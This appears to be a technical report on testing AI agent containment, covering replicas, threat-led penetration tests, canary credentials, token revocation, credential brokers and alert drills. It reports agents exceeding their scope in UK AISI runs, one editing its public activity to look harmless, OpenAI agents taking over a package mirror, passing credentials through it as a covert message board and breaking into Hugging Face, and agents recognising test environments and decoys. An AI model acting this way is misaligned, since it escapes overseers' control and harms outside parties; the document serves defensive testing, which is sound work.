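The six disagreements matter more than the 95 per cent agreement rate. In five of them, the replica was safer than production, so an attack that failed in the replica might succeed in the real cluster. Given the first row, the testers cannot claim that "an agent that controls a sandbox and the mirror cannot reach the internet", however many attacks the replica withstood.

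They can still make a narrower claim: "On 1 November 2026, an agent in the replica that controlled one sandbox and had no credentials from elsewhere tried to connect directly to 90 outside addresses and failed each time. The replica matched production on 57 of 60 network probes, and none of the three differences involved a direct connection to the internet."

The agreement rate can also mislead. Suppose instead that production had refused 114 of the 120 probes and allowed six. A replica with an unplugged network cable would refuse all 120 and also score 95 per cent, so the testers need plenty of probes that ought to succeed. They also can't treat the 5 per cent disagreement as an estimate for the whole cluster, because they chose the probes by hand. If they had drawn the 120 at random from all possible probes, the true disagreement rate would probably lie between about 2 and 11 per cent.

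Agreement between the test environment and production doesn't mean that either is secure. If a forbidden connection succeeds in both, the replica is accurate but the boundary is broken in both.

The five differences that made production less safe are faults in production that the probes uncovered. Perhaps an engineer opened the firewall for a repair and forgot to close it, or restored the maintenance permission by hand. The company should fix these faults in production and correct the replica's route to the build server. The testers should then repeat all 120 probes, because a repair can break something that used to match, and repeat them again whenever either environment changes.

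### Building a replica without revealing the original

Many companies describe their machines, networks and permissions in infrastructure code, files that a program can use to build the whole environment. UK AISI built its research platform this way, in Python. Running the same code in a separate cloud account is the easiest way to make a replica, and it avoids many copying mistakes. The code doesn't include changes people have made by hand, so the builder should also export production's current settings, compare them with the code and add whatever is missing.

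The builder then replaces the names and values. Each real name must be replaced by the same invented name wherever it appears, because a firewall rule and a permissions policy may both refer to the same machine. Similarly, if a rule applies to every address that begins with 10.20.1, all the machines in that group must receive new addresses that also share a beginning, and the rule must change to match. Otherwise, the rule will cover different machines in the replica, and the two environments will behave differently.

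Invented names can cause trouble if they belong to somebody. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Hexnode, a software vendor, reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which an OpenAI model exploited a real website after a misconfiguration. Some domain endings, such as ".test", are permanently reserved and can never lead to a real site, but they make it obvious to an agent that it is in a test. A builder who wants more convincing names can register them first.

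Changing the obvious names may not be enough to hide where the replica came from. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that, despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Builders should search for clues in places such as log files, security certificates, user names in file paths, code comments and the dates of past changes. They can also repeat UK AISI's experiment by asking an agent inside the finished replica to work out which organisation it belongs to.

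A replica is sensitive even without identifying details, because its structure has to match the original and therefore has the same weaknesses. Someone who obtained a copy of the invented cluster's replica would learn that the mirror's account leads to 61 secrets. The secrets would have false names, but the same path would work in production. The company should therefore restrict access to the replica, its infrastructure code and its test results as strictly as access to production, and delete copies it no longer needs. Until engineers have fixed the faults, the test results are the most dangerous part, because they list the attacks that worked.

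The replica also needs its own outer boundary, since testers will run hostile agents inside it. It should share no accounts, private links or administrators' passwords with production. Signing keys are easy to overlook. If the builder copies the identity system along with its signing key, an agent that takes over the replica can create administrator tokens that production will accept. Before any agent starts work, the builder should generate new keys and confirm that production rejects a token from the replica.

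## Testing live systems without endangering them

A replica can match production on every probe and still lack faults that depend on real secrets, staff, suppliers or load. To find these faults, a company has to test the systems it relies on every day, and it may damage them. Some banks in the European Union (EU) have to do this under detailed rules, and many businesses that handle payment cards run a much smaller test at least once a year. These rules address how to attack a working system safely, which is also a problem in testing AI containment, although they were not written for AI agents.

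### Faults that exist only in production

Some weaknesses come from information that has already left the organisation. Before a live test of a bank, specialists look for employees' leaked user names and passwords, web addresses that people could mistake for the bank's own, and material for sale on the dark web. The same search for a replica would find nothing, because its employees are invented and their passwords have never leaked.

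Other faults arise between two organisations. The open path in Anthropic's exercises, for example, came from a misunderstanding with a partner. A test copy can miss these faults because a company cannot copy its cloud provider or its contractors.

A test on a replica can also miss failures that occur only under production load. Suppose the log collector in the invented cluster can store 50,000 records an hour and discards the rest. During an attack, a replica that produces 5,000 records an hour would lose none of them, but production, at 60,000 an hour, would lose one in six, possibly including records of some of the attacker's actions.

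### Threat-led tests of banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU law that requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to be able to withstand and recover from computer failures and attacks, as EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* explains. Article 26, the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires companies selected by the authorities to undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), which imitates the methods of real attackers. These companies must be tested at least every three years, on the live production systems that support their critical or important functions. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, confirms that this requirement applies only to selected companies, while most of the law's testing rules apply to financial companies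 generally.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) is a technical standard for threat-led penetration tests. It follows TIBER-EU, an ethical hacking framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025). A threat-led test covers an attack on the whole organisation, including its people and procedures, whereas an ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation.

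The table lists the main groups in a bank's test and possible equivalents at an AI company.

| Group | Task in a bank's test | Knows in advance? | Possible equivalent in a containment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control team | Manages the test from inside the bank | Yes | A few senior staff who can see alerts but do not answer them |
| Threat intelligence provider | Studies likely attackers and proposes scenarios | Yes | A researcher who studies past escapes |
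| Testers, or red team | Carry out the attack | Yes | A script, a person or an AI agent |
| Test managers | Supervise on behalf of the authority | Yes | An outside evaluator or a government body |
| Defenders, or blue team | Protect the bank as usual | No | The on-call engineer and the cluster's operators |

The bank's board may also know about the test. The European Commission reasons that security staff who expected a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. The control team therefore stays as small as possible, uses a code name where it can, and consults the test managers before it involves any defender.

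This secrecy is also dangerous, because defenders who believe an attack is real may respond drastically. In the invented cluster, an engineer might cut power to the racks and lose days of training. The control team must learn of every detection and, if necessary, keep the response from escalating.

### Choosing targets and helping testers who get stuck

The bank lists all its critical functions and explains why each is included in the test or left out. For the included systems, it sets flags, which are the objectives the testers will try to reach. The bank's board and the authority both approve the list. The intelligence provider then gathers information for about four weeks, and the head of the control team selects at least three scenarios. At most one may be based on a possible future threat instead of a known one.

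AI companies could usefully copy the list of exclusions. An engineer who has to write down why a test omits the package mirror may realise that nobody had thought of the mirror as a boundary.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. If the testers cannot get further, the control team may give them a leg-up, which is information or access that lets them continue from the next step. The testers plan possible leg-ups before the attack and report afterwards which ones they used.

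Suppose testers spend five weeks trying to escape from a sandbox in the invented cluster and fail. In the sixth week, the control team gives them control of the mirror, and within two days they reach the 61 secrets. The company can claim that the sandbox resisted these testers for five weeks, but it must also admit that someone who controlled the mirror could reach the secrets. The test does not show that an agent could have got from the sandbox to the secrets unaided, but without the leg-up the company would have learned nothing about the route from the mirror to the secrets.

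### When the test stops and who sees the results

A test can continue after the defenders notice it. The control team proposes a way to keep it secret, and the test managers decide whether to accept. In exceptional circumstances, if the test threatens data, equipment or important services, the head of the control team may suspend it. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the testers and defenders may instead finish part of it together (purple teaming).

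The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) advises banks to make sure before the test that they can restore the systems from backups. Afterwards, the testers must remove any malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they captured. The technical standard also calls for kill switches tied to the scope and dates of the test.

The testers report to the control team within four weeks after the attack ends. The control team passes the report to the defenders and the test managers, and the defenders write their own report on which steps they detected. The testers and defenders replay the attack within ten weeks after it ends. The authority later receives a summary and a repair plan. Officials can ask for versions of these reports without sensitive information.

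The authority then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise it. The ECB allows the test manager to withhold recognition if, for example, somebody has compromised the test's secrecy or there is strong evidence of foul play. But the ECB does not treat the test as pass or fail, so a bank can receive the attestation even if the testers reached every flag. The attestation does not have to include the flaws found or the flags reached, and neither Article 26 nor the technical standard requires anyone to publish the findings. Outsiders may therefore learn that an authority supervised a proper test without learning how well the bank's defences worked.

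Threat-led tests are also slow. A bank that used all the time allowed for the main steps would need about 60 weeks from the first notice to the repair plan, even with the shortest permitted attack. By comparison, OpenAI's rebuilt mirror held for less than 47 hours. These tests are a good way to learn how an organisation responds to an attack, but they cannot support a claim about firewall rules that change every week.

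### Segmentation tests for payment cards

The payment card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, includes a much narrower test that is easier to repeat. A business can use segmentation, which means putting the systems that handle card data on a separate part of its network, so that it does not have to apply the whole standard everywhere else.

Under requirement 11.4.5, a business that relies on segmentation must test it at least every 12 months and after any change to its segmentation controls. Requirement 11.4.6 shortens the interval to six months for service providers, which handle card data for other businesses or can affect the security of that data. The test must cover every segmentation control in use and confirm that the card systems are isolated from everything outside the standard's scope. The tester may be an employee, but must be qualified and organisationally independent.

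The tester typically tries to reach the card systems from a network outside the protected part. Any successful connection that the rules should have blocked is a fault. The test doesn't show whether staff would notice an intruder, but its result is easy to interpret and to compare with the previous one.

The requirement to test after changes matters more for containment than the yearly schedule. If a boundary breaks at a random time and only scheduled tests can reveal it, the fault will go undetected for an average of six months with yearly tests, three months with half-yearly tests and 30 minutes with an hourly automated probe. An AI company could run such a probe from one sandbox and from the mirror, and repeat the full test whenever somebody changes the firewall, the mirror or the permissions.

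A test of direct connections can miss a path that runs through an intermediate system. PCI DSS reduces this problem by extending its requirements to systems that can connect to the card systems. By the same logic, a test of the invented cluster should include the mirror and start with the tester in control of it.

### What an AI tester adds to the risk

The EU rules rely heavily on the testers' professional conduct. An outside testing team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, five references, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Its members must not attack systems outside the agreed scope, destroy equipment without authorisation or disclose results without permission. People who break these rules may lose their careers, but an AI agent faces no comparable penalty, so an AI company has to enforce the limits by other means.

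In July 2026, 10 of UK AISI's runs with open internet access led to unsanctioned actions. The institute was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The targets were simulated, and virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. But the institute had switched off the developers' classifiers and had not told the agents to leave real systems and people alone. One model took almost all the unsanctioned actions the institute reported.

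| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. The most serious attempts failed, but several came close to succeeding and were stopped by a vigilant person, such as the volunteer who refused an agent's malicious code. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, because the internet connection was already open.

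Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. At that rate, if the runs were independent, a trial of five would have had a 31 per cent chance of showing no overstepping. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. A short, uneventful trial is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to use on live systems.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the agents closely enough to notice until the institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute is now adding monitoring that follows each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the evaluation's scope.

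In some runs, a faulty prompt made matters worse by leading the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. But agents also exceeded that scope in runs where they had the information they needed, so fixing the prompt would not have been enough.

UK AISI warns that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and cannot yet say how likely they are elsewhere. But a containment test with an autonomous attacker would recreate several of those conditions, because the agent would have a difficult goal, few safeguards and real systems within reach.

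### The METR–Redwood pilot at OpenAI

An outside reviewer can examine a live system without releasing an agent on it. METR and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in a pilot review of the company's internal system for monitoring its agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises.

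These terms address AI companies' worry, reported by Reuters, that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Company devices and escorts make that harder, but they also let the company see what the evaluators are examining.

OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. The review covered the monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding that system during the review. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report,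 adds that the pilot was not intended to make the system fully transparent to the public.

### Rules for a live containment test

Together, these cases suggest an order of work in which the least dangerous tester goes first. For the invented cluster, it might look like this:

| Stage | Tester | What the tester may do | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed script | Try harmless connections from one sandbox and the mirror to the company's own outside server | Explain every unexpected result |
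| 2 | A person | Follow an approved plan against named production systems, without reading real secrets | Restore everything the tester changed |
| 3 | An autonomous agent | Look for routes in a sanitised replica, with no access to production | Have a person review each route |
| 4 | A person or a script | Try the reviewed routes in production, and stop at the first proof that they work | Repair the faults and repeat stage 1 |

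Even the first stage needs some care, because a connection attempt that is harmless from one sandbox could overload the mirror if all 400 made it at once.

In this arrangement, the agent searches for an attack where it can do little damage, and a more predictable tester then checks whether the attack works on the real system. The tester may also find some routes that exist only in production, but will probably miss others that only an agent would find. A company that decides it must run an agent in production should use technical limits on every destination, an automatic end time and a monitor that can block actions immediately. The result will then apply only to an agent under those restrictions.

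One named person should have the authority to stop the test without asking permission, and a deputy with the same authority should be able to take over. They should agree in advance on the conditions for stopping, such as contact with a system that is not on the list or a slowdown in a service that customers use. They also need a stop command that works independently of the agent. Because the named person works for the company under test, an outside observer should receive the reason for any early stop. Otherwise, the company could end a test just before it produced an embarrassing result.

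Testers and defenders should keep separate records. Suppose the testers' log contains 40 actions and the cluster's sensors flag 34, of which 31 match the log. The sensors missed nine actions, and the three unmatched alerts could be false alarms, actions the testers didn't log, or a real intruder. If the tester is an AI agent, the log must be stored where the agent cannot alter it. In UK AISI's runs, one agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.

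The choice of tester also affects the result. The ECB warns that internal testers have an unrealistic advantage because they already know what the defenders can detect, and that they may be less open about what they find. Under Article 26, a bank that uses its own testers must hire outside ones for every third test, and the largest banks may use only outside testers. An AI company could run the harmless probes itself and use outside testers only to check the claims it wants other people to believe.

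### What outsiders need to see

A company keeps a test secret beforehand so that its defenders behave as they normally would, and that reason no longer applies once the test ends. Afterwards, it may withhold details to stop attackers from using flaws that still work, to protect its reputation, or both. If the company alone decides what to remove from the published findings, readers cannot tell why it withheld those details.

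Company review does not always suppress bad news. METR (2026) disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. The post still reported a higher detected cheating rate for the model than for any public model METR had tested with the same agent program. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also addresses whether redactions mattered to its conclusions. Readers of OpenAI's later summary had no comparable assurance, because the evaluators could not disclose the redactions independently.

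Stricter publication rights might lead some companies to refuse access, and outsiders would learn even less. METR and Redwood accepted narrow terms for a first pilot and expect more transparency in future. Those terms seem reasonable for one pilot but a poor basis for public claims about containment. People outside the company need to know the attack's starting position, any help the attacker was given, how many routes succeeded, and whether anyone outside the company checked the repairs, but they rarely need to know exactly how the attack worked.

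Disclosure in tiers can give each group what it needs:

| Reader | What the reader should receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers responsible for repairs | The full method and logs for their systems | Immediately |
| Outside evaluator or regulator | All findings, including leg-ups and early stops, with the most sensitive details on company devices | Before the company makes a public claim |
| Maker of the affected software | The flaw, without the company's own configuration | As soon as the testers confirm it |
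| Public | The scoped claim, the number and type of failures, the state of repairs, and who could redact the report | By a date set before the test |

The evaluator should also be free to say whether a redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. This would not reveal any attack method, and it would let readers know when the public version is misleading.

OpenAI has since agreed to further assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can receive source code and access to monitoring systems when their work requires it, and that public reports will follow. METR's work includes assessing monitoring, which could let it check the repairs it had not verified after the pilot.

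## Testing identity systems and secret stores with planted credentials

When a tester uses a real password to show that an agent can steal it, the test itself compromises the password. Planted credentials avoid this problem because the company loses nothing if they leak. The tester creates a secret that looks real, puts it where a real one would be, and watches what happens to it.

A valueless secret opens nothing, and it shows whether the secret store withholds what it should. A canary credential, whose account has no permissions, shows whether anyone notices a theft. With these and an ordinary test account, the operators of the invented cluster can make four measurements:

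| Question | What the tester plants | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does the store refuse a sandbox that asks for a forbidden secret? | A valueless secret under the same access policy as a real one | An authorised account can read it and the sandbox cannot |
| Does use of a stolen credential raise an alert? | A canary credential | An alert reaches the pager within the agreed time |
| How long does a revoked identity keep working? | A test account with a 60-minute token | Every service refuses the token within the agreed time |
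| Can a revoked identity get a new token? | The same test account | Every route fails |

### Whether a sandbox can read a forbidden secret

The tester picks a real secret that no sandbox should read, such as the password for the cluster's backups, and creates a worthless one under the same policy. The name matters because some policies cover every secret whose name begins with a certain word. The tester then reads the planted secret from an authorised account to show that it exists and that the store is working. Finally, the tester requests it using a sandbox's identity. The store should refuse the request and record the refusal. Each planted secret tests only one policy, so the tester needs one for every policy that protects the cluster's 200 secrets.

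A secret can also leak after the store has properly released it. The package mirror, for example, might write its registry password to a log. To check for this, the tester can have the mirror use a planted password on a test registry for a week. The password is a long random string that occurs nowhere else, so the tester can search for it in logs, caches, environment variables and backups. If a copy turns up, real secrets are probably leaking the same way.

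The search should include encoded copies, which a search for the plain text alone would miss. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for exposed keys. About a third of the keys they found were in simple encodings that anyone can reverse.

### Whether anyone notices a stolen credential

To test the alarm, a person or a script uses the canary credential from inside a sandbox and records how long the alert takes to arrive. An ordinary test credential used the same way should not trigger an alert. The tester then repeats both steps from the mirror and from a machine outside the cluster, since each may send its records to a different place.

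Each location should have its own canary. In *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), researchers left a login password in public cloud storage and changed it every hour. When somebody used one of these passwords, the researchers could link the login to the address that had downloaded it. With a different canary in each of the 400 sandboxes, the operators could tell which sandbox a stolen credential came from.

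This procedure shows that the alarm works when somebody uses the canary, but a real agent may never use it. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested small language models as attackers against an imitation records service with a real weakness, a debugging page that revealed a working key. In the first experiment, the decoys were elsewhere on the service and included a backup file with a canary key. In both sessions with decoys, the model ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six requests.

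Ghifiardi then moved the canary to the debugging page, in place of the real key. A second small model attacked the service 20 times under each of three conditions:

| Debugging page | Attacks that exported the records | Attacks in which the defence blocked the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals a working key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

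Removing the leak stopped the theft, and the canary added detection. In the one attack that went undetected, the model read the page but then tried a credential that the service did not recognise. The prompt had told the model where the page was, so an agent that has to search for credentials might well find the canary less often. The study, a preprint by a single researcher, used one artificial target and models far smaller than those that attacked Hugging Face. Still, it suggests that a canary belongs where an agent is likely to look for a credential it needs. In the invented cluster, that could be the mirror's settings file.

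### Why a canary may stay silent

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance that an agent touches a canary as k/(m + k), if the agent can see m real credentials and k canaries, cannot tell them apart, and picks one at random. Suppose an agent controls the mirror and can read its 61 secrets, and the operators have added six canaries. The chance is 6/67, or 9 per cent, if the agent uses one credential, and about 64 per cent if it uses ten different ones. An agent that knows which credential it wants will use only that one and touch no canary.

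An agent may also recognise a decoy. Canaries made from a template can have telltale prefixes, lengths or checksums. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an automated attack program that identified open-source honeypots (decoy systems) 97 per cent of the time when its prompt listed clues, and 19 per cent without them. But *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which agents kept acting on traps that they said they had recognised. A recognised canary may therefore still work, but a company shouldn't count on an agent using it.

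The operators can measure how easily a model distinguishes their own canaries from other secrets. In a replica, they could give the model 20 canaries and 20 synthetic secrets in the production format, and ask it to sort them. A score of about 20 out of 40 would suggest that the model is guessing, while a much higher score would mean that the canaries need to be improved.

In *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens*, Bourke and Grzelak (2018) write that human attackers who learn about planted credentials get nervous, perhaps enough to abandon real ones. Nobody has shown that this deters AI agents, and an agent undeterred by the risk of being caught may keep trying credentials.

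Canaries can also catch an agent that nobody suspected. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but used the canary from the debugging page instead, and the defence blocked it. Ghifiardi treats this as a false alarm and recommends a mild, reversible response, such as a 15-minute block. In a containment test, this would be a real finding, because the agent used a credential that nobody had given it.

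A working canary credential shows that the company monitors one path. If it triggers no alert, it may be that no agent used that path, or an agent may have recognised the decoy or taken a path without a canary.

### How long a revoked identity keeps working

Revoking an account rarely ends its access instantly. Many identity systems issue self-contained, digitally signed tokens that list the account, its permissions and an expiry time. A service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the identity system, so it will keep accepting a token until the token expires, even after somebody revokes the account.

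Services can check every request with the identity system instead. This makes revocation much faster, but it slows each request, and a failure of the identity system can then stop the services that depend on it. Many services compromise by caching, or reusing the last result for a few minutes. Large providers have a further delay because changes must spread across many servers. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that changes to users, roles and policies may not take effect everywhere at once, and tells customers to verify that a change has spread before they depend on it.

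Suppose the invented cluster's services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a revoked token works until it expires. If an operator revokes a 60-minute token at a random moment in its life, the agent keeps its access for up to 60 minutes, and for 30 on average. If the operator revokes one token in each of the 400 sandboxes at the same time, and the tokens' starting times are spread evenly over the previous hour, about 200 will still work after 30 minutes and about 100 after 45.

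The average is too low an estimate for an agent that prepares. If the identity system allows early renewal and the agent renews its token every minute, the token will always have at least 59 minutes left. Operators should therefore plan for the maximum.

Ten-minute tokens would reduce the time the agent could keep access after revocation to a maximum of ten minutes and an average of five, but the identity system would have to issue at least 2,400 tokens an hour instead of 400. If services checked revocation on each request, the agent would lose access almost immediately. If they cached the result for five minutes, the agent could keep access for up to five minutes.

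To measure how long a token actually keeps working after its account is revoked, the tester creates a test account and uses its token to send harmless requests several times a second to every service that accepts it. The tester then revokes the account and records the time of the last successful request to each service. The tester should keep sending requests for several minutes after the last success, repeat the test many times, and report the longest delay.

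Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, used this method on keys for Google's online services. Deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes across ten trials, and for up to 23 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. These keys have no short expiry time, and Leon attributes the delay to the deletion spreading gradually across Google's servers. Leon works for Aikido, a security vendor that benefits from attention to such flaws, but the test is simple enough for others to repeat. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report as a top-priority bug on 22 May 2026, so the figures may be out of date.

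The trials also show why a single check is misleading. PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for 23 minutes, research shows* reports that one minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5 per cent in another. A tester who sent one request at that point in the second trial would have had a 95 per cent chance of a refusal, and might have concluded that the key no longer worked.

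Revocation can be much faster when every request passes through one checkpoint. Ghifiardi gave an attacking program a valid token and had it log in to a honeypot. The login triggered an alert that made a gateway block the program, and the gateway refused its next request no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began. A legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests in the meantime. An earlier version took up to 266 milliseconds. Each figure is a single measurement on a small system, so it shows that such speed is possible but can't be used to predict how fast revocation would be at a large company.

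However, the gateway blocked the program but did not cancel the token. If the program had passed the token to another program, as OpenAI's agents did with credentials on their message board, the second program could probably have used it. A tester should therefore try the revoked token from a second machine.

### Whether a revoked identity can get a new token

Even a prompt revocation achieves little if the agent can replace what it has lost. After revoking the test account, the tester should try to get another token by every route an agent might use:

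- renew the old token
- log in again with a password or key left on the machine
- use the old token to take on a different role
- request a token without logging in, at every address that issues them
- ask a shared service, such as the mirror, to make the request
- present a token signed with a key that the company has retired

The third route can extend access well beyond the life of one token. Suppose an operator revokes an account whose 60-minute token has just been issued, and the identity system checks only the token's signature when the agent requests a role. In the 59th minute, the agent exchanges the old token for a role token that lasts another 60 minutes. It keeps access until the 119th minute, almost two hours after the revocation. The identity system can prevent this by checking the account's current status before issuing any new token.

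OpenAI's experience shows why the list should cover every address that issues tokens. According to OpenAI, three days after its rebuilt mirror went into service, agents used an address connected to the mirror's web interface to obtain one-year tokens without logging in. These tokens did not lead to administrator access, but a test limited to the functions engineers had blocked in the rebuild would have missed this route. The recovered signing key later opened another route.

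Testers should try replacing a signing key in a replica first, because the change can lock out every legitimate user. They sign a token with the current key, replace the key, and check that each service rejects the token. A service that has cached the old key may still accept the token.

### How soon strangers use leaked keys

The acceptable delay depends on how quickly an attacker would use a stolen credential. Several field studies have measured this by planting keys in public places. *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (Help Net Security, 2024) describes an experiment by Clutch Security in which attackers tended to exploit AWS keys within minutes if they were planted on GitHub or Docker Hub, a library of ready-made containers, and after several hours if they were planted on PyPI.

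Codatus' *We leaked 75 AWS keys to see who watches private repos* describes a similar experiment from June 2026. The company put working keys in 75 private code repositories and made each repository public for between one minute and 12 hours. Someone first used a key after six minutes. Outside parties used the keys 139 times, mostly to check that they still worked, and only one party probed the account behind a key. Making the repositories private again did not protect the keys. *We made 75 private repos public on a timer*, by peternovakdev, adds that one party kept checking the captured keys for a day afterwards.

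Both companies have a commercial interest in alarming results. Clutch Security is a security vendor, and the Codatus study came out of work on a tool that monitors changes to repository settings. But SANS Internet Storm Center also received alerts within minutes of posting canary keys on GitHub. Almost all of them came from a single company, and the author soon turned them off because there were so many.

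These studies measure automated scanning of well-known websites, so they don't show how fast an agent inside a sandbox would act. Ghifiardi provides a little evidence from one experiment with several cooperating agents, three of which used a canary 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. An agent this fast could do a great deal in the 30 minutes it has, on average, before revocation takes effect in the invented cluster.

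Public canaries are also too noisy for a containment test. A canary credential that exists only inside a sandbox is far more useful, because a stranger's scanner cannot find it. If somebody uses it from an outside address, it has almost certainly left the sandbox.

### How long leaked secrets stay valid

Owners respond to exposed keys much more slowly than attackers do. Demir and colleagues found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months. After the researchers began warning owners, the number of working keys fell from 1,175 to 865 in 14 days and to 660 (56%) after 172 days.

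Owners were quicker to take keys off their websites. The number still on display fell from 1,405 to 706 in the first 14 days. But deleting a key from a web page doesn't affect copies others have already made. The researchers suggest that some owners thought removal was enough, while others used the same key for several purposes and found it too burdensome to replace.

GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70 per cent a year earlier. GitGuardian sells tools that detect leaked secrets, so it benefits from a high figure, but the academic study is consistent with its finding. The company says teams leave secrets in place because replacing them could interrupt a working service.

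These figures help explain why OpenAI's agents found working credentials in public. They also suggest a further test of a company's own secret store. The tester sets up a harmless service that depends on a planted secret, replaces the secret, and checks that the service keeps running and the old value no longer works. A company that has never practised this may hesitate to replace a secret in an emergency.

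### Giving an agent a secret or a broker

The simplest way to let an agent use an outside service is to give it the key. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that many agent frameworks tell developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables. An agent that holds a key can leak it. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested seven models and found that they disclosed credentials to illegitimate destinations, sometimes when the user had not asked them to log in to anything. Explicitly checking the destination could reduce these leaks and help agents finish legitimate tasks.

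A credential broker, such as CrowdStrike's proxy, keeps the key and makes requests on the agent's behalf. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), the broker runs in its own container beside the agent and limits the destination, size and frequency of requests. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that permits only narrowly defined actions, but it presents an evaluation plan and no results.

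A broker makes theft of the key much harder, but it does not prevent misuse. An agent that may ask the broker to delete files can delete them without ever seeing the key. The two designs therefore need different tests:

| Design | Main danger | Test with planted credentials |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds the secret | It copies the secret or sends it elsewhere | Give it a canary, search for copies, watch for use from other machines, and time the revocation |
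| A broker holds the secret | The agent misuses the broker, or the broker sends the secret to the wrong place | Search the agent's environment, request forbidden destinations and actions, and inspect what arrives at the tester's own server |

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) show how to run the second kind of test in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own broker. As a control, their program first made a GitHub request that required a login, and the request succeeded although the program held no key. They then searched the sandbox's environment variables and files for keys, and contacted three echo services, which return whatever they receive. None returned a key. An unrelated service also rejected their requests because they lacked a login, so the broker had not sent it a usable key.

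All 16 probes had the expected security result. In a separate check, one connection failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. No key leaked, but the failure shows why testers should score security and function separately, since a broker that never works would otherwise look perfectly secure.

Kenney and colleagues did not test what happens when an approved server redirects a request to another address, or when an attacker controls an approved destination. The invented cluster's tester can check redirects with two servers and a planted key. The broker is allowed to send the key to the first server but not the second, and the first server redirects the request to the second. If the key reaches the second server, the broker has failed. The tester should then request a forbidden action at the approved server, because a broker that checks only the destination would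 allow it.

A broker also makes revocation easier. If the agent has never held the key, the operator can block the agent at the broker without replacing the key or disturbing other users. But the broker is a shared service that holds many secrets. As with the mirror, a tester should assume that an agent has taken it over and count the secrets the agent could read. If one broker held all 200 secrets in the invented cluster, an agent that took it over could read all of them.

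## Drills for alert routes and pause mechanisms

A canary alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring tools raised three alerts about its agents. The first came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but staff permanently shut down the evaluation only after the third. A useful drill therefore has to run from the sensor's first signal to proof that the agents have stopped, and include the people who respond to the alerts.

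### Three alerts at OpenAI

In late May, before any of these alerts, an internal team at OpenAI noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or realise what the agents' messages meant.

On 27 June, less than 28 hours after agents had made themselves administrators of the package mirror, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services it can reach. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, they linked it to agents that were using the mirror as a message board and as a stepping stone into the network. This diagnosis was largely right, but the on-call staff then wrongly advised that the run did not need to stop.

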